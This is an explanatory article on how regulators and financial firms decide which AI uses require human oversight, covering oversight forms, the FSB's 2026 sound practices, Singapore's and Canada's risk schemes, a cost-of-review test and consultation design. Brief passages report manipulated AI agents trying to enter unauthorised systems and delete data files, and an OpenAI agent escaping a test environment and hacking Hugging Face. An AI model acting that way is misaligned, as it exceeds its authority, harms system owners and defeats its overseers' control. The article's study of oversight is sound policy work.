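# How regulators and industry decide together which AI uses require human oversight

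## What human oversight requirements are and why regulators consult on them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which people can approve, monitor, correct or stop what an AI system does. Legislators and regulators increasingly require it, but only for some uses. A spam filter can run unattended, but few people would accept that for a system that refuses mortgages. An oversight requirement is a rule or supervisory expectation that a specific AI use must have a specific form of human oversight. An AI use is one system doing one task in one setting, so a bank that has the same language model summarise research notes and answer customers' complaints has two uses, and may need human oversight for only one of them.

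In December 2024, three speakers at the annual conference of the Alberta Securities Commission (ASC), which regulates capital markets in that Canadian province, urged regulators to specify which AI uses require a human decision-maker. Investment Executive, a financial trade publication, reported the panel's view, and the ASC (2024) agenda lists the session on 4 December.

One of the speakers, Chad Langager, chief executive of the investment research firm AlphaLayer, said that how much human involvement an AI use needs depends on how well the model performs and how serious an error would be. In Langager's view, deploying large sums of capital needs a person, credit scoring needs only supervision to guard against problems such as bias, and high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders in fractions of a second, can run without anyone. These classifications are open to argument. For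 example, a lender's staff could supervise a scoring model by watching its overall approval rates and still miss an applicant it wrongly refused.

Martin Petrin, a law professor at Western University, told the conference that Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) recommended human oversight for every situation. He objected that not every application needs it and that overly restrictive guidance can stifle innovation. The bill containing AIDA died a month after the panel, on 6 January 2025, when the prime minister resigned and the parliamentary session ended, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?*. Many people had seen the lack of significant prior consultation with industry or civil society as a serious fault, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*. Without a general act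 in force, much of the panel's question remained for the provinces and sector regulators to answer.

### Forms of oversight

"Human oversight" covers arrangements that differ greatly in cost and effect. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described six common forms in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The examples below are also the FSB's.

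- Human-in-the-loop: a person must approve each AI decision before it takes effect. This may suit work in which accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim.
- AI-in-the-loop: AI helps people do the overseeing, for instance by raising automated alerts that staff then answer. Firms may need this as they come to run more AI uses than their staff can watch.
- Human-on-the-loop: the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in periodically or when alerted. A chatbot answers routine inquiries, and a human agent takes over when the software detects frustration.
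- Human-in-command: people decide how much autonomy a system has, set its limits and manage its overall impact. The FSB had in mind highly autonomous systems such as AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction.
- Kill switch: people can halt the system, or move its work back to human staff by degrees. A firm can use one to disable algorithmic trading.
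- Contestability: customers can appeal against an output and obtain redress, as when someone challenges a loan refusal that looks biased.

These forms of oversight differ mainly in when a person acts. Approval comes before any harm, but someone has to give it every time. An appeal comes afterwards and takes few resources to offer, but it corrects only the errors that a customer notices and has the energy to pursue. A kill switch limits how long a fault can continue, but it doesn't help in the individual case.

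A single AI use can have several forms of oversight at once. For AI agents that move customers' money, the FSB's draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a certain transaction value. A bank could therefore let an agent make small transfers while a person monitors it, require approval for large ones, and keep a kill switch for both. This makes the contrast between the ends of Langager's range less sharp. Nobody approves each order in high-frequency trading that runs "alone", but it can still have a kill switch. Applicants refused by a supervised credit-scoring model can still be allowed to appeal.

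The vocabulary of human oversight is not settled. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses "human in the loop" for any individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, whether or not that person's approval is necessary. Two firms could both promise a human in the loop and mean different things, so a regulator that uses the phrase has to define it.

Specifying the form of oversight also doesn't settle what the person is for. Correcting errors is the obvious purpose, but Crootof and colleagues listed many others, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects, taking responsibility, slowing a process down, and keeping a human in a job. A requirement can serve one purpose and fail at another. For example, a benefits office that guarantees every applicant a conversation with an official may treat people with more respect but catch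 none of the software's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues argued that policymakers often add a person wherever an algorithm seems weak, without asking what the person is for or how the two will work together. They called this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

### The instruments that can carry a requirement

More than forty government policies in the United States required some human involvement in algorithmic decisions by the time Crootof and colleagues wrote. Law can also encourage firms indirectly to keep a person involved, for instance through liability rules, or it can discourage or prohibit human involvement. A regulator that wants an explicit requirement can choose among instruments that differ in who can change them and how fast. The times below are rough and vary by country.

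| Instrument | Who can change it | Usual time to change | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Years | Binding |
| Secondary rule | A minister or regulator, within powers that a statute grants | Many months to a few years | Binding |
| Technical standard | A standards body, through committees of experts | Often several years | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory |
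| Guidance | The body that issued it | Weeks to months | Not binding by itself |
| Supervisory expectation | The officials who examine firms | Days to months | Informal, but hard for a supervised firm to ignore |

Guidance can move quickly. The FSB opened its consultation on 10 June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October. It contains 12 voluntary practices, including one on human oversight, and the FSB has promised to update them as the technology evolves, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). National regulators can move even faster. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) posted examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 5 October 2026 and modified the page on 1 December.

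Voluntary guidance can still put pressure on firms. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden told clients that the FSB's practices were likely to influence supervisors, and advised financial institutions to consider measuring their own governance against them. An examiner who has read the practices may ask a bank why it does something else, and the bank will want an answer ready. Regulators can therefore use guidance to change firms' behaviour quickly, but without the debate that a statute would get. A customer who suffers when a firm ignores the guidance may also have no legal claim based on it. A legislature can put the general duty in a statute and leave the list of uses to an instrument that a regulator can amend.

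### Why neither side can decide well alone

Firms hold most of the facts needed to decide which AI uses require human oversight. For example, if a bank's fraud model screens 500,000 payments a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, approving every payment would take about 16,700 hours of work a day, or about 2,080 people on eight-hour shifts. If the model referred only the 1% of payments about which it was least certain, the bank would need 21 people. If a proper review took thirty seconds, the bank could check every payment with about 520 people. Whether full approval is impractical or just expensive depends on the volume, the review time and the share of doubtful cases. The bank can look up or measure these, but the regulator usually has to ask the bank for them.

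The bank also has a financial reason to answer "two minutes", because it pays the reviewers, while the customer whose payment the model wrongly blocks bears much of the harm. Similar interests make general arguments for lighter duties hard to weigh. A firm may reasonably argue that regulators should set broad principles and leave the details to it, because detailed rules fit some firms badly and go out of date quickly. But the firm would also save money if regulators agreed, and a regulator cannot tell from the argument alone how much each reason motivates the firm.

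Regulators answer to the public, and they can compare firms and weigh harms that no single firm bears, but they lack a close view of the systems in use. The FSB based its account of AI adoption partly on surveys and authorities' contacts with industry. Some of the most useful evidence is available only because a firm chose to share it. DIGIT reported that one case study in the final guidance came from a large life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

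Firms also lack some information about their AI, because many of them buy it from suppliers. Suppliers withhold some details for commercial reasons. The FSB pointed out that the documents they do provide may describe how they built a model without explaining how a bank can fit it safely into its own systems. Regulators and firms therefore both depend on suppliers to answer some questions about oversight.

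Petrin argued to the Alberta audience that regulators need not fully understand something to regulate it effectively, because they can rely on disclosures, risk management policies and third-party certificates. This seems right for checking whether a firm manages its risks in an orderly way, but it is less convincing for choosing which uses need human oversight. That choice depends on how much harm errors would cause and whether reviewers would catch them, and a disclosure is the firm's own account of its system.

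Asking firms for help risks what political scientists and economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because officials who learn about AI mainly from the firms that deploy it may come to see the burden of oversight more clearly than the harm from errors. Trade associations can also pay staff to answer every consultation, while a refused loan applicant probably never hears of one. FSB (2026) lists banking and insurance associations from several countries among the respondents to its draft. Their presence does not prove capture, and the outcome was mixed. The FSB kept its practices voluntary, but its final text called for more intensive human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses and for clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as Reuters reported in The Express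 Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

Technology changes faster than law, which makes it even harder for regulators to work alone. Digital Journal's sponsored article *Canadian securities regulators share their efforts to position Canada for success* reports that the regulators called rapid change one of their greatest challenges at the ASC's 2023 conference. The Canadian government introduced AIDA in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Parliament had still not passed it two and a half years later. Regulators' advice can also change within months. In June 2026, the FSB's draft advised firms to adapt their personnel controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By October, the FSB had dropped the comparison and, as The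 Express Tribune reported, warned that agents "do not reason like humans". Firms often encounter new uses and their failures before regulators do, which is a practical reason to keep consulting them after a rule takes effect.

### The steps of the task

Regulators and firms generally begin by ranking AI uses by how serious an error would be and who would bear the consequences, because that shows where human oversight might be worthwhile. They then settle who takes part in the dialogue and how it runs, so that the firms with the most at stake do not supply all the evidence. Next they test claims about whether a form of oversight is technically feasible. They also have to measure whether reviewers catch the system's errors, since people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

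With those findings, the regulator can write a rule that specifies which uses it covers and what counts as meaningful involvement, so that a firm cannot comply by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them. If a firm later argues that its system has performed well enough to need less human review, the regulator can let it reduce review in stages, under supervision, and restore the review if errors rise. The last step is to revise the requirements as AI changes, which requires both sides to return to their ranking and add new uses.

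## Deciding which uses need review from the cost of errors

Regulators and firms cannot rank AI uses from a list of models alone, because a use also depends on the task and setting. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to the FSB's consultation, warned that rules based on the type of technology would control minor uses of new technology too tightly and powerful uses of familiar technology too loosely.

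### Separating a system into uses

A firm can find the uses that may need review by tracing a system's output and marking each point where it affects someone. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, did this for a customer-service chatbot in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Training the model and connecting it to the company's computers both carry risks, but the chatbot makes decisions about customers only in live conversation. Even there, telling a customer where to find a form needs only periodic checks, while approving a reimbursement may need human oversight. They added that constant human intervention in photo-cleanup software would probably cause more errors, but they gave no measurements.

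The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells workplace automation, set different levels of human oversight for a single AI agent. Before letting the agent handle internal IT requests, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to how systems exchange data, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reported saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gave no error rates, so the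 case does not show whether it chose the right level of oversight for each type of request.

AI tools that sort cases for officials to decide are easy to overlook. The UK Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications, and when campaigners challenged it, the department replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to *When Is a Decision Automated?*. It promised a review and agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. Allocation can still matter a great deal to an applicant if it affects how closely an official looks at the file. Canada's federal rules avoid this gap by covering systems that support a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final one, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

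AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises organisations to set oversight for each system individually, even when two are technically similar. A translation model needs less checking when it translates restaurant menus than when it translates medicine leaflets. Firms could keep dividing uses into smaller groups indefinitely, so it is reasonable to stop when a wrong output would do about the same harm in every case in a group.

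### Criteria for ranking

The usual starting point is the severity of an error, which depends on the sector. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) contrasted a hospital that gives a wrong diagnosis with a clothes shop that recommends the wrong garment. Reversibility matters almost as much. IMDA pointed out that an agent can rebook a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but an agent that emails an outsider or enters into a contract may not be able to undo it.

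An appeal can make a harmful decision reversible. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement while a firm makes a decision from human intervention afterwards, when someone asks for a person to review a significant decision that software made alone. The reviewer must be able to change the result. A successful appeal reduces the harm only if the correction comes in time. For example, a bank that wrongly blocks a rent payment may not release it until after the tenant has received an eviction notice.

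The number of people affected can change the type of harm as well as its size. The PDPC gives the example of a stock recommendation algorithm. One investor who follows bad advice loses money, but if enough investors follow it at once, they can make the whole market more volatile.

How often errors happen is separate from how bad they are. A firm should measure the error rate on the cases the system will face, and for different groups of people, because the average can be 2% when the rate for one group is 10%. Autonomy also makes errors by AI agents more likely. IMDA considers an agent that chooses its own steps less predictable than one that follows a set procedure, and it lists complex tasks and exposure to untrusted websites as other sources of error.

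An AI system's speed and explainability affect whether human review is useful. The FSB included explainability among the features that should determine a financial firm's oversight, and the PDPC wants a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis to see the factors behind a suggestion and their weights. Without that information, the doctor has to diagnose the patient from scratch or trust the suggestion. The ride-hailing company Grab told the PDPC that it makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for people to review. It let the system run without human approval because of this volume and because a poor allocation rarely hurts anyone.

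Grab needed both reasons. If difficulty of review were enough, a dangerous use could go without oversight just because it was fast. The PDPC's framework comes close to allowing this, since it treats feasibility as one factor in choosing the human role and cites high-speed trading as a case where human approval isn't feasible. Yet the PDPC also suggested that algorithmic trading facilities may carry more risk than automated approval of travel insurance. Ranking the harm first and dealing with feasibility afterwards is safer. If nobody can review a harmful use in time, the firm can limit what the system may do, install a kill switch, or keep the task away from AI, as Dayos did with security changes.

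### Singapore's matrix

The PDPC published the second edition of its voluntary *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* in January 2020. An organisation that follows it begins by deciding what it wants from the AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions. It then defines the harm a wrong decision could do and places the use on a two-by-two matrix of severity and probability. It chooses a human role based on that result and any other relevant factors, and reviews the choice regularly.

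The framework offers three roles for people: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop (which the PDPC usually calls human-over-the-loop) and human-out-of-the-loop, where the system decides and nobody can override it.

The matrix does not assign a role to each cell. In the PDPC's worked example, an online shop recommends food to its customers. The severity is low because customers decide what to buy, so the PDPC concludes that no human is necessary, whether errors are common or rare. The PDPC's short guide, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), places the roles along one scale from low to high severity and probability. This helps when both are low or both are high, but it does not show what to do about errors that would be severe but unlikely.

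Firms therefore have a lot of discretion. Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions comply with regulation, chose human-in-the-loop because interpreting the results takes expertise and mistakes could be expensive for its users. For tuning the same model, it chose human-over-the-loop. DBS Bank also chose human-over-the-loop for its anti-money-laundering model after considering the matrix, Computer Weekly reported. Another bank that worried more about wrongly accusing customers could use the same matrix and require human approval for each case.

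IMDA's framework for agents, which it last updated on 5 June 2026, builds on the 2020 framework without replacing it. It keeps probability and severity but breaks them into factors, such as whether an agent can only read data or also change it. It also describes four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps such as writing to a database.
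- The agent operates and needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent operates while a person observes, perhaps auditing its actions afterwards.

No score automatically leads to any of these levels. IMDA's firmest advice is to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. This partly fills the gap in the matrix, because an irreversible action would need approval even if errors were rare.

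### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government applies a more mechanical scheme to its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers administrative decisions that affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. It does not bind banks or other private firms, but a regulator could borrow its method.

A department first completes the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and another 41, worth up to 77, that cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of those 77 points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

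| Level | Score | Likely impact | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

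These roles come from the 2023 text of the Directive. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the same division but proposed adding human quality assurance and a power to override at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people would also review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. The government last amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Human involvement still increases with the level, according to the government's May 2026 page on the questionnaire.

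The scheme is easier to check than Singapore's, partly because departments must publish their results. But small differences in points can determine whether a person must make the decision. A system with 96 risk points scores 57% and falls in Level III, where a person must decide. With the 15% deduction, it scores 48% and falls in Level II, where the software may decide alone. The precautions that earn the deduction include audit trails and privacy safeguards, which are worth having but do not make a wrong refusal less harmful.

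The weights also don't guarantee that a system used for grave decisions will reach Level III. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, and questions about impact carry 52. A system that scored the maximum for impact and for the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need at least 26 more from other answers to reach Level III. Many such systems will get those points, for instance because they use sensitive personal data. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one, which can lower the level. A regulator that adapted the questionnaire for industry would do better to give unknown answers the highest score, so that firms have a reason to find out.

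### A test of whether review pays

Neither scheme estimates how many errors a reviewer would catch, or compares that benefit with the cost of the review. A simple test does both. Review pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The left side is the average benefit of reviewing one case, where p is the system's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from each error. On the right, c is the cost of the review (including delay), f is the rate at which reviewers overturn correct outputs, and M is the loss each time they do.

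Suppose a lender uses software to refuse loans, and 2% of its refusals are wrong (all figures are illustrative). Each wrong refusal costs $5,000, and a reviewer catches 40% of them, so review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.40 × $5,000, or $40 per refusal. Each review costs $12. Reviewers also wrongly overturn 1% of correct refusals, at a loss of $1,000 each, which adds 0.98 × 0.01 × $1,000, or $9.80. Review therefore costs $21.80 per refusal, which is $18.20 less than it saves.

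If reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the benefit falls to $20, which is less than the review costs. The break-even catch rate is about 22%, so the decision depends on the catch rate, which firms often don't know and have to measure. For routing a customer's query to the right department, the catch rate hardly matters. If a mistake costs $20 and the other figures stay the same, the benefit is $0.16 per query, and even a perfect reviewer would save only $0.40, less than the $2 cost of a review.

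The result also depends on whose losses count. When the lender refuses a good borrower, it may lose only $500 in profit, while the borrower bears the rest of the $5,000 loss. If the lender counts only its own loss, the benefit of review falls to $4, which is less than its cost. A regulator that asks firms to apply the test should therefore specify that L includes losses to customers and third parties.

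A firm can review only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the lender's software can identify the tenth of refusals about which it is least certain, and 15% of those are wrong. Reviewing one of them brings a benefit of $300 on average and costs about $20. Only about 0.6% of the other refusals are wrong, so the average benefit of reviewing one is $11, which is less than the cost. The lender would do best to send only the uncertain refusals to a person, provided that the software is in fact wrong more often when it is less certain.

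Most of the ranking criteria fit into the test. Severity, irreversibility and the lack of an appeal all raise L, while poor explainability tends to lower d. The number of people affected makes no difference if errors are independent, because costs and benefits grow together. But if one fault can harm thousands of people at once, someone watching overall results may notice it sooner than someone reviewing cases one at a time.

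The test is least reliable for rare disasters. With a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 million loss and a 40% catch rate, review is worth $40 per case, as in the loan example. But nobody can estimate such a small probability with much confidence, and if the true probability is ten times lower, the benefit is $4. For these uses, a regulator has good reason to require human approval without waiting for a reliable estimate.

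### What the test leaves out

Many people would object that rights, dignity and accountability have no price. They have good reason to, because measuring harm in money makes it look smallest for people who have the least. Suppose software wrongly refuses someone a $300 emergency benefit. With the other loan figures unchanged, review is worth $2.40 and fails the test, although the claimant may go without food, while the borrower who stood to lose $5,000 gets a reviewer.

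A regulator could raise L to reflect hardship, but that would answer only part of the objection. Someone wronged by the state or a bank may be owed a hearing and a named person who answers for the decision, even if the average saving from review doesn't cover the reviewer's wages. Legal systems already let people contest a small fine at a hearing that costs more than the fine.

Regulators and industry have good reason to count the cost of requiring human review and to check that the review works, because paying reviewers takes money from other uses and a reviewer who approves everything does little for anyone's dignity. But these reasons do not show that the requirement should be dropped whenever its estimated costs exceed its benefits.

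A scheme can accommodate the objection by setting a minimum human role before anyone calculates the cost of errors. For example, *Data subject rights* (2025), data protection guidance from the financial free zone Abu Dhabi Global Market, tells organisations not to make decisions with legal repercussions for a person by automated processing alone, even if the person has not invoked any right. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also starts from rights. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.

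The regulator would first ask whether a use can seriously affect someone's legal position, liberty or livelihood. The EU's list of high-risk uses is one way to identify such cases. If it can, a minimum human role is required, and the cost test can only add to it. For all other uses, such as routing queries, the regulator can rely on the cost test alone. The minimum need not be a person approving every case. A right to have a person reconsider the decision, as in the United Kingdom, may be enough where a late correction repairs most of the harm, but it would be a poor safeguard for someone facing deportation.

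The required minimum can also be more than one reviewer. A Council of Europe document quotes an EU rule under which nobody may act on certain biometric identifications until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match. The rule applies regardless of the system's error rate or the reviewers' wages. But it has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat double confirmation as disproportionate. The exception lets governments weigh the burden of review in settings where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

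## Choosing who takes part and how the dialogue runs

To rank AI uses by how serious their errors would be, a regulator needs figures that firms hold and judgements about harm that firms should not make alone. A lender, for example, knows what it pays a reviewer, but a refused applicant knows more about the effects of being refused. The regulator therefore has to decide whom to ask, and how, before it can rely on the answers.

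### Who has something to contribute

Regulators can use the list of AI uses to decide whom to invite. If a hospital uses AI to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, its managers know how many scans arrive and what staff cost, and the supplier knows how it tested the model. Radiologists know how long a proper second look takes on a busy night, and patients know how a late diagnosis affected them. Regulators can easily overlook the radiologists, because an employer normally answers on behalf of its staff. But a manager who has promised savings may give a more optimistic figure than the radiologists would.

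Suppliers are also easy to miss, because financial regulators often have no direct authority over them. In its response to the FSB's draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other capital market firms, asked for AI developers to join the discussions between industry and officials. It said that most of the large language models its members use come from a few suppliers that do not share their training data or testing methods (GFMA, 2026).

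People affected by AI decisions are the hardest to bring in, because taking part is rarely worth the expense for any one of them. Suppose an oversight requirement would cost each of ten lenders $5 million a year and save a million borrowers $80 each. The borrowers would gain $80 million in total and the lenders would lose $50 million. But if a good consultation response costs $20,000 to write, it is worth the money for every lender and for no individual borrower. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A regulator that only invites comments can expect to hear mostly from the lenders.

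### Four forms of dialogue

Regulators mostly choose among four forms, and often use more than one. The speeds below are typical rather than fixed.

| Form | Speed | Openness | Who gets heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Weeks for comments, then months to a final text | Anyone can respond, and regulators often publish the responses | Organisations with staff to write responses |
| Standing public-private forum | Fast once it exists | Regulators usually select the members | Firms and experts with a seat |
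| Standards committee | Years | Experts join through national standards bodies | Employers that can spare experts for years |
| Negotiated rulemaking | Often years | Meetings are usually public, but seats are few | Groups with a seat, each of which may be able to block agreement |

A written consultation works best when there is already a draft to criticise. The European Commission held a written consultation when preparing guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. The main weakness of this format is that respondents address the regulator and not each other. If a bank claims that a review takes two minutes and a trade union claims ten, neither has to respond to the other's evidence. A regulator can easily fix this by publishing the responses and allowing two more weeks for replies.

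Standing forums let officials ask follow-up questions and hear about problems before anyone drafts a rule. The Bank of England and the FCA ran an AI Public-Private Forum from October 2020 to February 2022 and set up a successor, the AI Consortium, in 2025. Japan's Financial Services Agency started its own forum that year.

The FSB's draft describes the work of another British forum, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, which maintains a library of severe but plausible scenarios that financial firms can use to test their defences. The group added AI scenarios in 2026. In one of them, a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and steal data. GFMA praised the group as a model of collaboration, but collaborating on this subject was relatively easy because no bank wants criminals creating staff accounts. The interests of banks and their customers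 are less aligned on whether a bank should pay someone to check refused loans. A forum of firms and officials is good for finding out how such a check could work but poorly suited to deciding whether customers should get it.

Standards committees go into more technical detail. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the EU's AI Act, including one on human oversight. Their joint AI committee missed its April 2025 deadline. Such a committee can specify, for instance, what information a reviewer's screen must show or how quickly a stop button must work. It has no special competence to decide how much protection a job applicant deserves, and the EU kept the list of high-risk uses in the act itself.

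### Evidence on negotiated rulemaking

In negotiated rulemaking, the regulator and representatives of the affected groups draft the rule together. The American lawyer Philip Harter proposed the method in 1982, and Congress gave it a legal framework in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Under the act, an agency first considers whether the rule would significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests. It then forms a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, at least one of them from the agency. Consensus means every interest agrees, unless the committee chooses another definition. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency uses the agreed text as its proposal, as far as the law allows, and then asks the public for comments as usual.

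Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits, reasoning that people seldom sue over a rule they helped write. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), focusing on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's negotiated rules took about three years on average, barely less than comparable rules it wrote the conventional way. Opponents challenged six of its twelve negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of all EPA rules and about a third of its more important ones.

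Harter replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had measured the wrong things. He argued that the average time included delays unrelated to the negotiations. He also objected to counting every lawsuit equally, regardless of how it ended or whether it challenged something the committee had agreed on. Coglianese answered that it was unfair to remove awkward cases from the negotiated group without doing the same for conventional rules.

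Coglianese and Harter disagree in large part because they asked different questions. Coglianese measured what happens when an agency chooses to negotiate, including when the talks go badly, while Harter came closer to measuring what a genuine agreement achieves. A regulator deciding whether to negotiate needs Coglianese's figure, because it cannot know in advance whether the parties will agree or whether its own superiors will honour the agreement.

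Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. Even if negotiation had no effect and opponents challenged a third of important rules, there would be about an 18% chance of them challenging six or more out of twelve. But the figures also don't support the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits, which was one of the main reasons for using it.

Negotiation may have other benefits. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making*, interviewed people who had taken part in negotiated and conventional EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated rated the process more highly and reported learning more from it. Such learning could matter for human oversight, where a union may not know how many cases arrive each hour and a software company may never have watched a reviewer at work. The higher ratings are weaker evidence of a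 benefit, since people who spend months on an agreement have a reason to think well of it, and people who were left out did not rate the process.

Negotiated rulemaking seems to suit narrow questions. The US Department of Education, which has to negotiate most of its rules on federal student aid, can identify colleges, lenders and student groups to invite. A regulator could do the same for a single use of AI, such as software that screens applicants for nursing jobs. But it would struggle to find 25 people who could speak for everyone affected by AI in finance.

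### The FSB's consultation

The FSB's consultation on its 12 sound practices shows how a written process can work on a tight schedule. Respondents had six weeks, from 10 June to 22 July 2026, and the FSB published the final text twelve weeks later. Members had worked "on an accelerated timeframe", according to an official quoted in FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026), and planned to deliver the final report as part of the United States' work in the G20.

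The draft included seven questions, covering benefits and risks, clarity, balance, flexibility, definitions and the case studies (two questions). None was about which AI uses need human oversight or what form it should take, so respondents who cared about this had to raise it elsewhere in their responses.

On 7 July, with two weeks left for comments, Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. She chaired the FSB committee to which GFMA addressed its letter. A small organisation that wanted stricter rules might reasonably have wondered whether a response was worth the effort, although officials are entitled to explain their views during a consultation and many people would agree with Bowman's.

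#### Who responded

FSB (2026) lists 123 respondents. The counts below are approximate, because some small firms' names reveal little about what they do.

| Type of respondent | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology suppliers, consultancies and other firms or organisations | 47 | 38% |
| Trade associations and other industry bodies | 32 | 26% |
| Banks, insurers, exchanges and payment companies | 19 | 15% |
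| Individuals | 17 | 14% |
| Public authorities and their networks | 4 | 3% |
| Academic and professional bodies | 2 | 2% |
| Public-interest groups | 2 | 2% |

About 80% of the respondents fall in the first three rows. The two public-interest groups are Better Markets, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, and Finance Watch, its rough equivalent in Europe. No trade union appears by name. The Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment is an Indian association of financial technology firms, so it belongs in the second row despite its name.

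The individuals do not necessarily represent ordinary customers either. One of them, Devin, described having held senior positions in regulated financial services. Such expertise is useful, but the FSB cannot learn from it what customers experience when an AI system freezes their accounts.

Counting names also hides differences in size. GFMA is one entry but represents three regional associations in Europe, Asia and North America. A large bank can respond on its own and again through several associations. Regulators should therefore give little weight to how many responses support a position, and more to whether anyone has supplied evidence for it.

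#### Two views of when people are needed

GFMA urged the FSB to avoid language that firms or supervisors could read as requiring human oversight for every use of AI. It argued that for low-risk uses and internal productivity tools, automated controls, alerts, independent tests and comparisons with other models may work as well as manual review and be easier to sustain. It wanted firms to remain accountable and supervisors to judge whether oversight works in practice, regardless of the formal review steps in place.

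Much of this is reasonable. If a bank uses AI to suggest titles for internal documents, having a person approve each title adds nothing. But the draft allowed for such cases. It asked for human oversight appropriate to a use's materiality (roughly, how much it matters to the firm and its customers), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The six forms of oversight it listed included people responding to automated alerts and stepping in only when necessary. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* read the draft as steering banks away from reviewing each decision by an AI agent, since an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal. GFMA was therefore objecting mainly to how supervisors might interpret the draft. That concern is fair, because an examiner with a checklist may ask for a human reviewer whether or not one would help.

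GFMA also asked the FSB to leave "materiality" undefined and to state that firms are best placed to work out how to assess it. This request could have a larger effect, because if the level of oversight depends on materiality and each firm assesses it in its own way, each firm largely decides which of its uses need human oversight. The firm would then be choosing how much to spend on preventing losses that partly fall on its customers.

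Better Markets approached the draft from those losses. In Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*, the group argued that firms have the least reason to manage risks that fall on others, and that a voluntary menu might end up as a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". It made several requests that bear on human oversight:

- For every material or high-risk use, a named senior person should answer for the outcomes, even when nobody can explain a particular decision. The firm should not be able to pass this responsibility to a supplier.
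- There should be a strong presumption against full autonomy for AI agents that handle customers' money or make decisions with legal consequences for consumers. A firm that wanted full autonomy would have to justify it.
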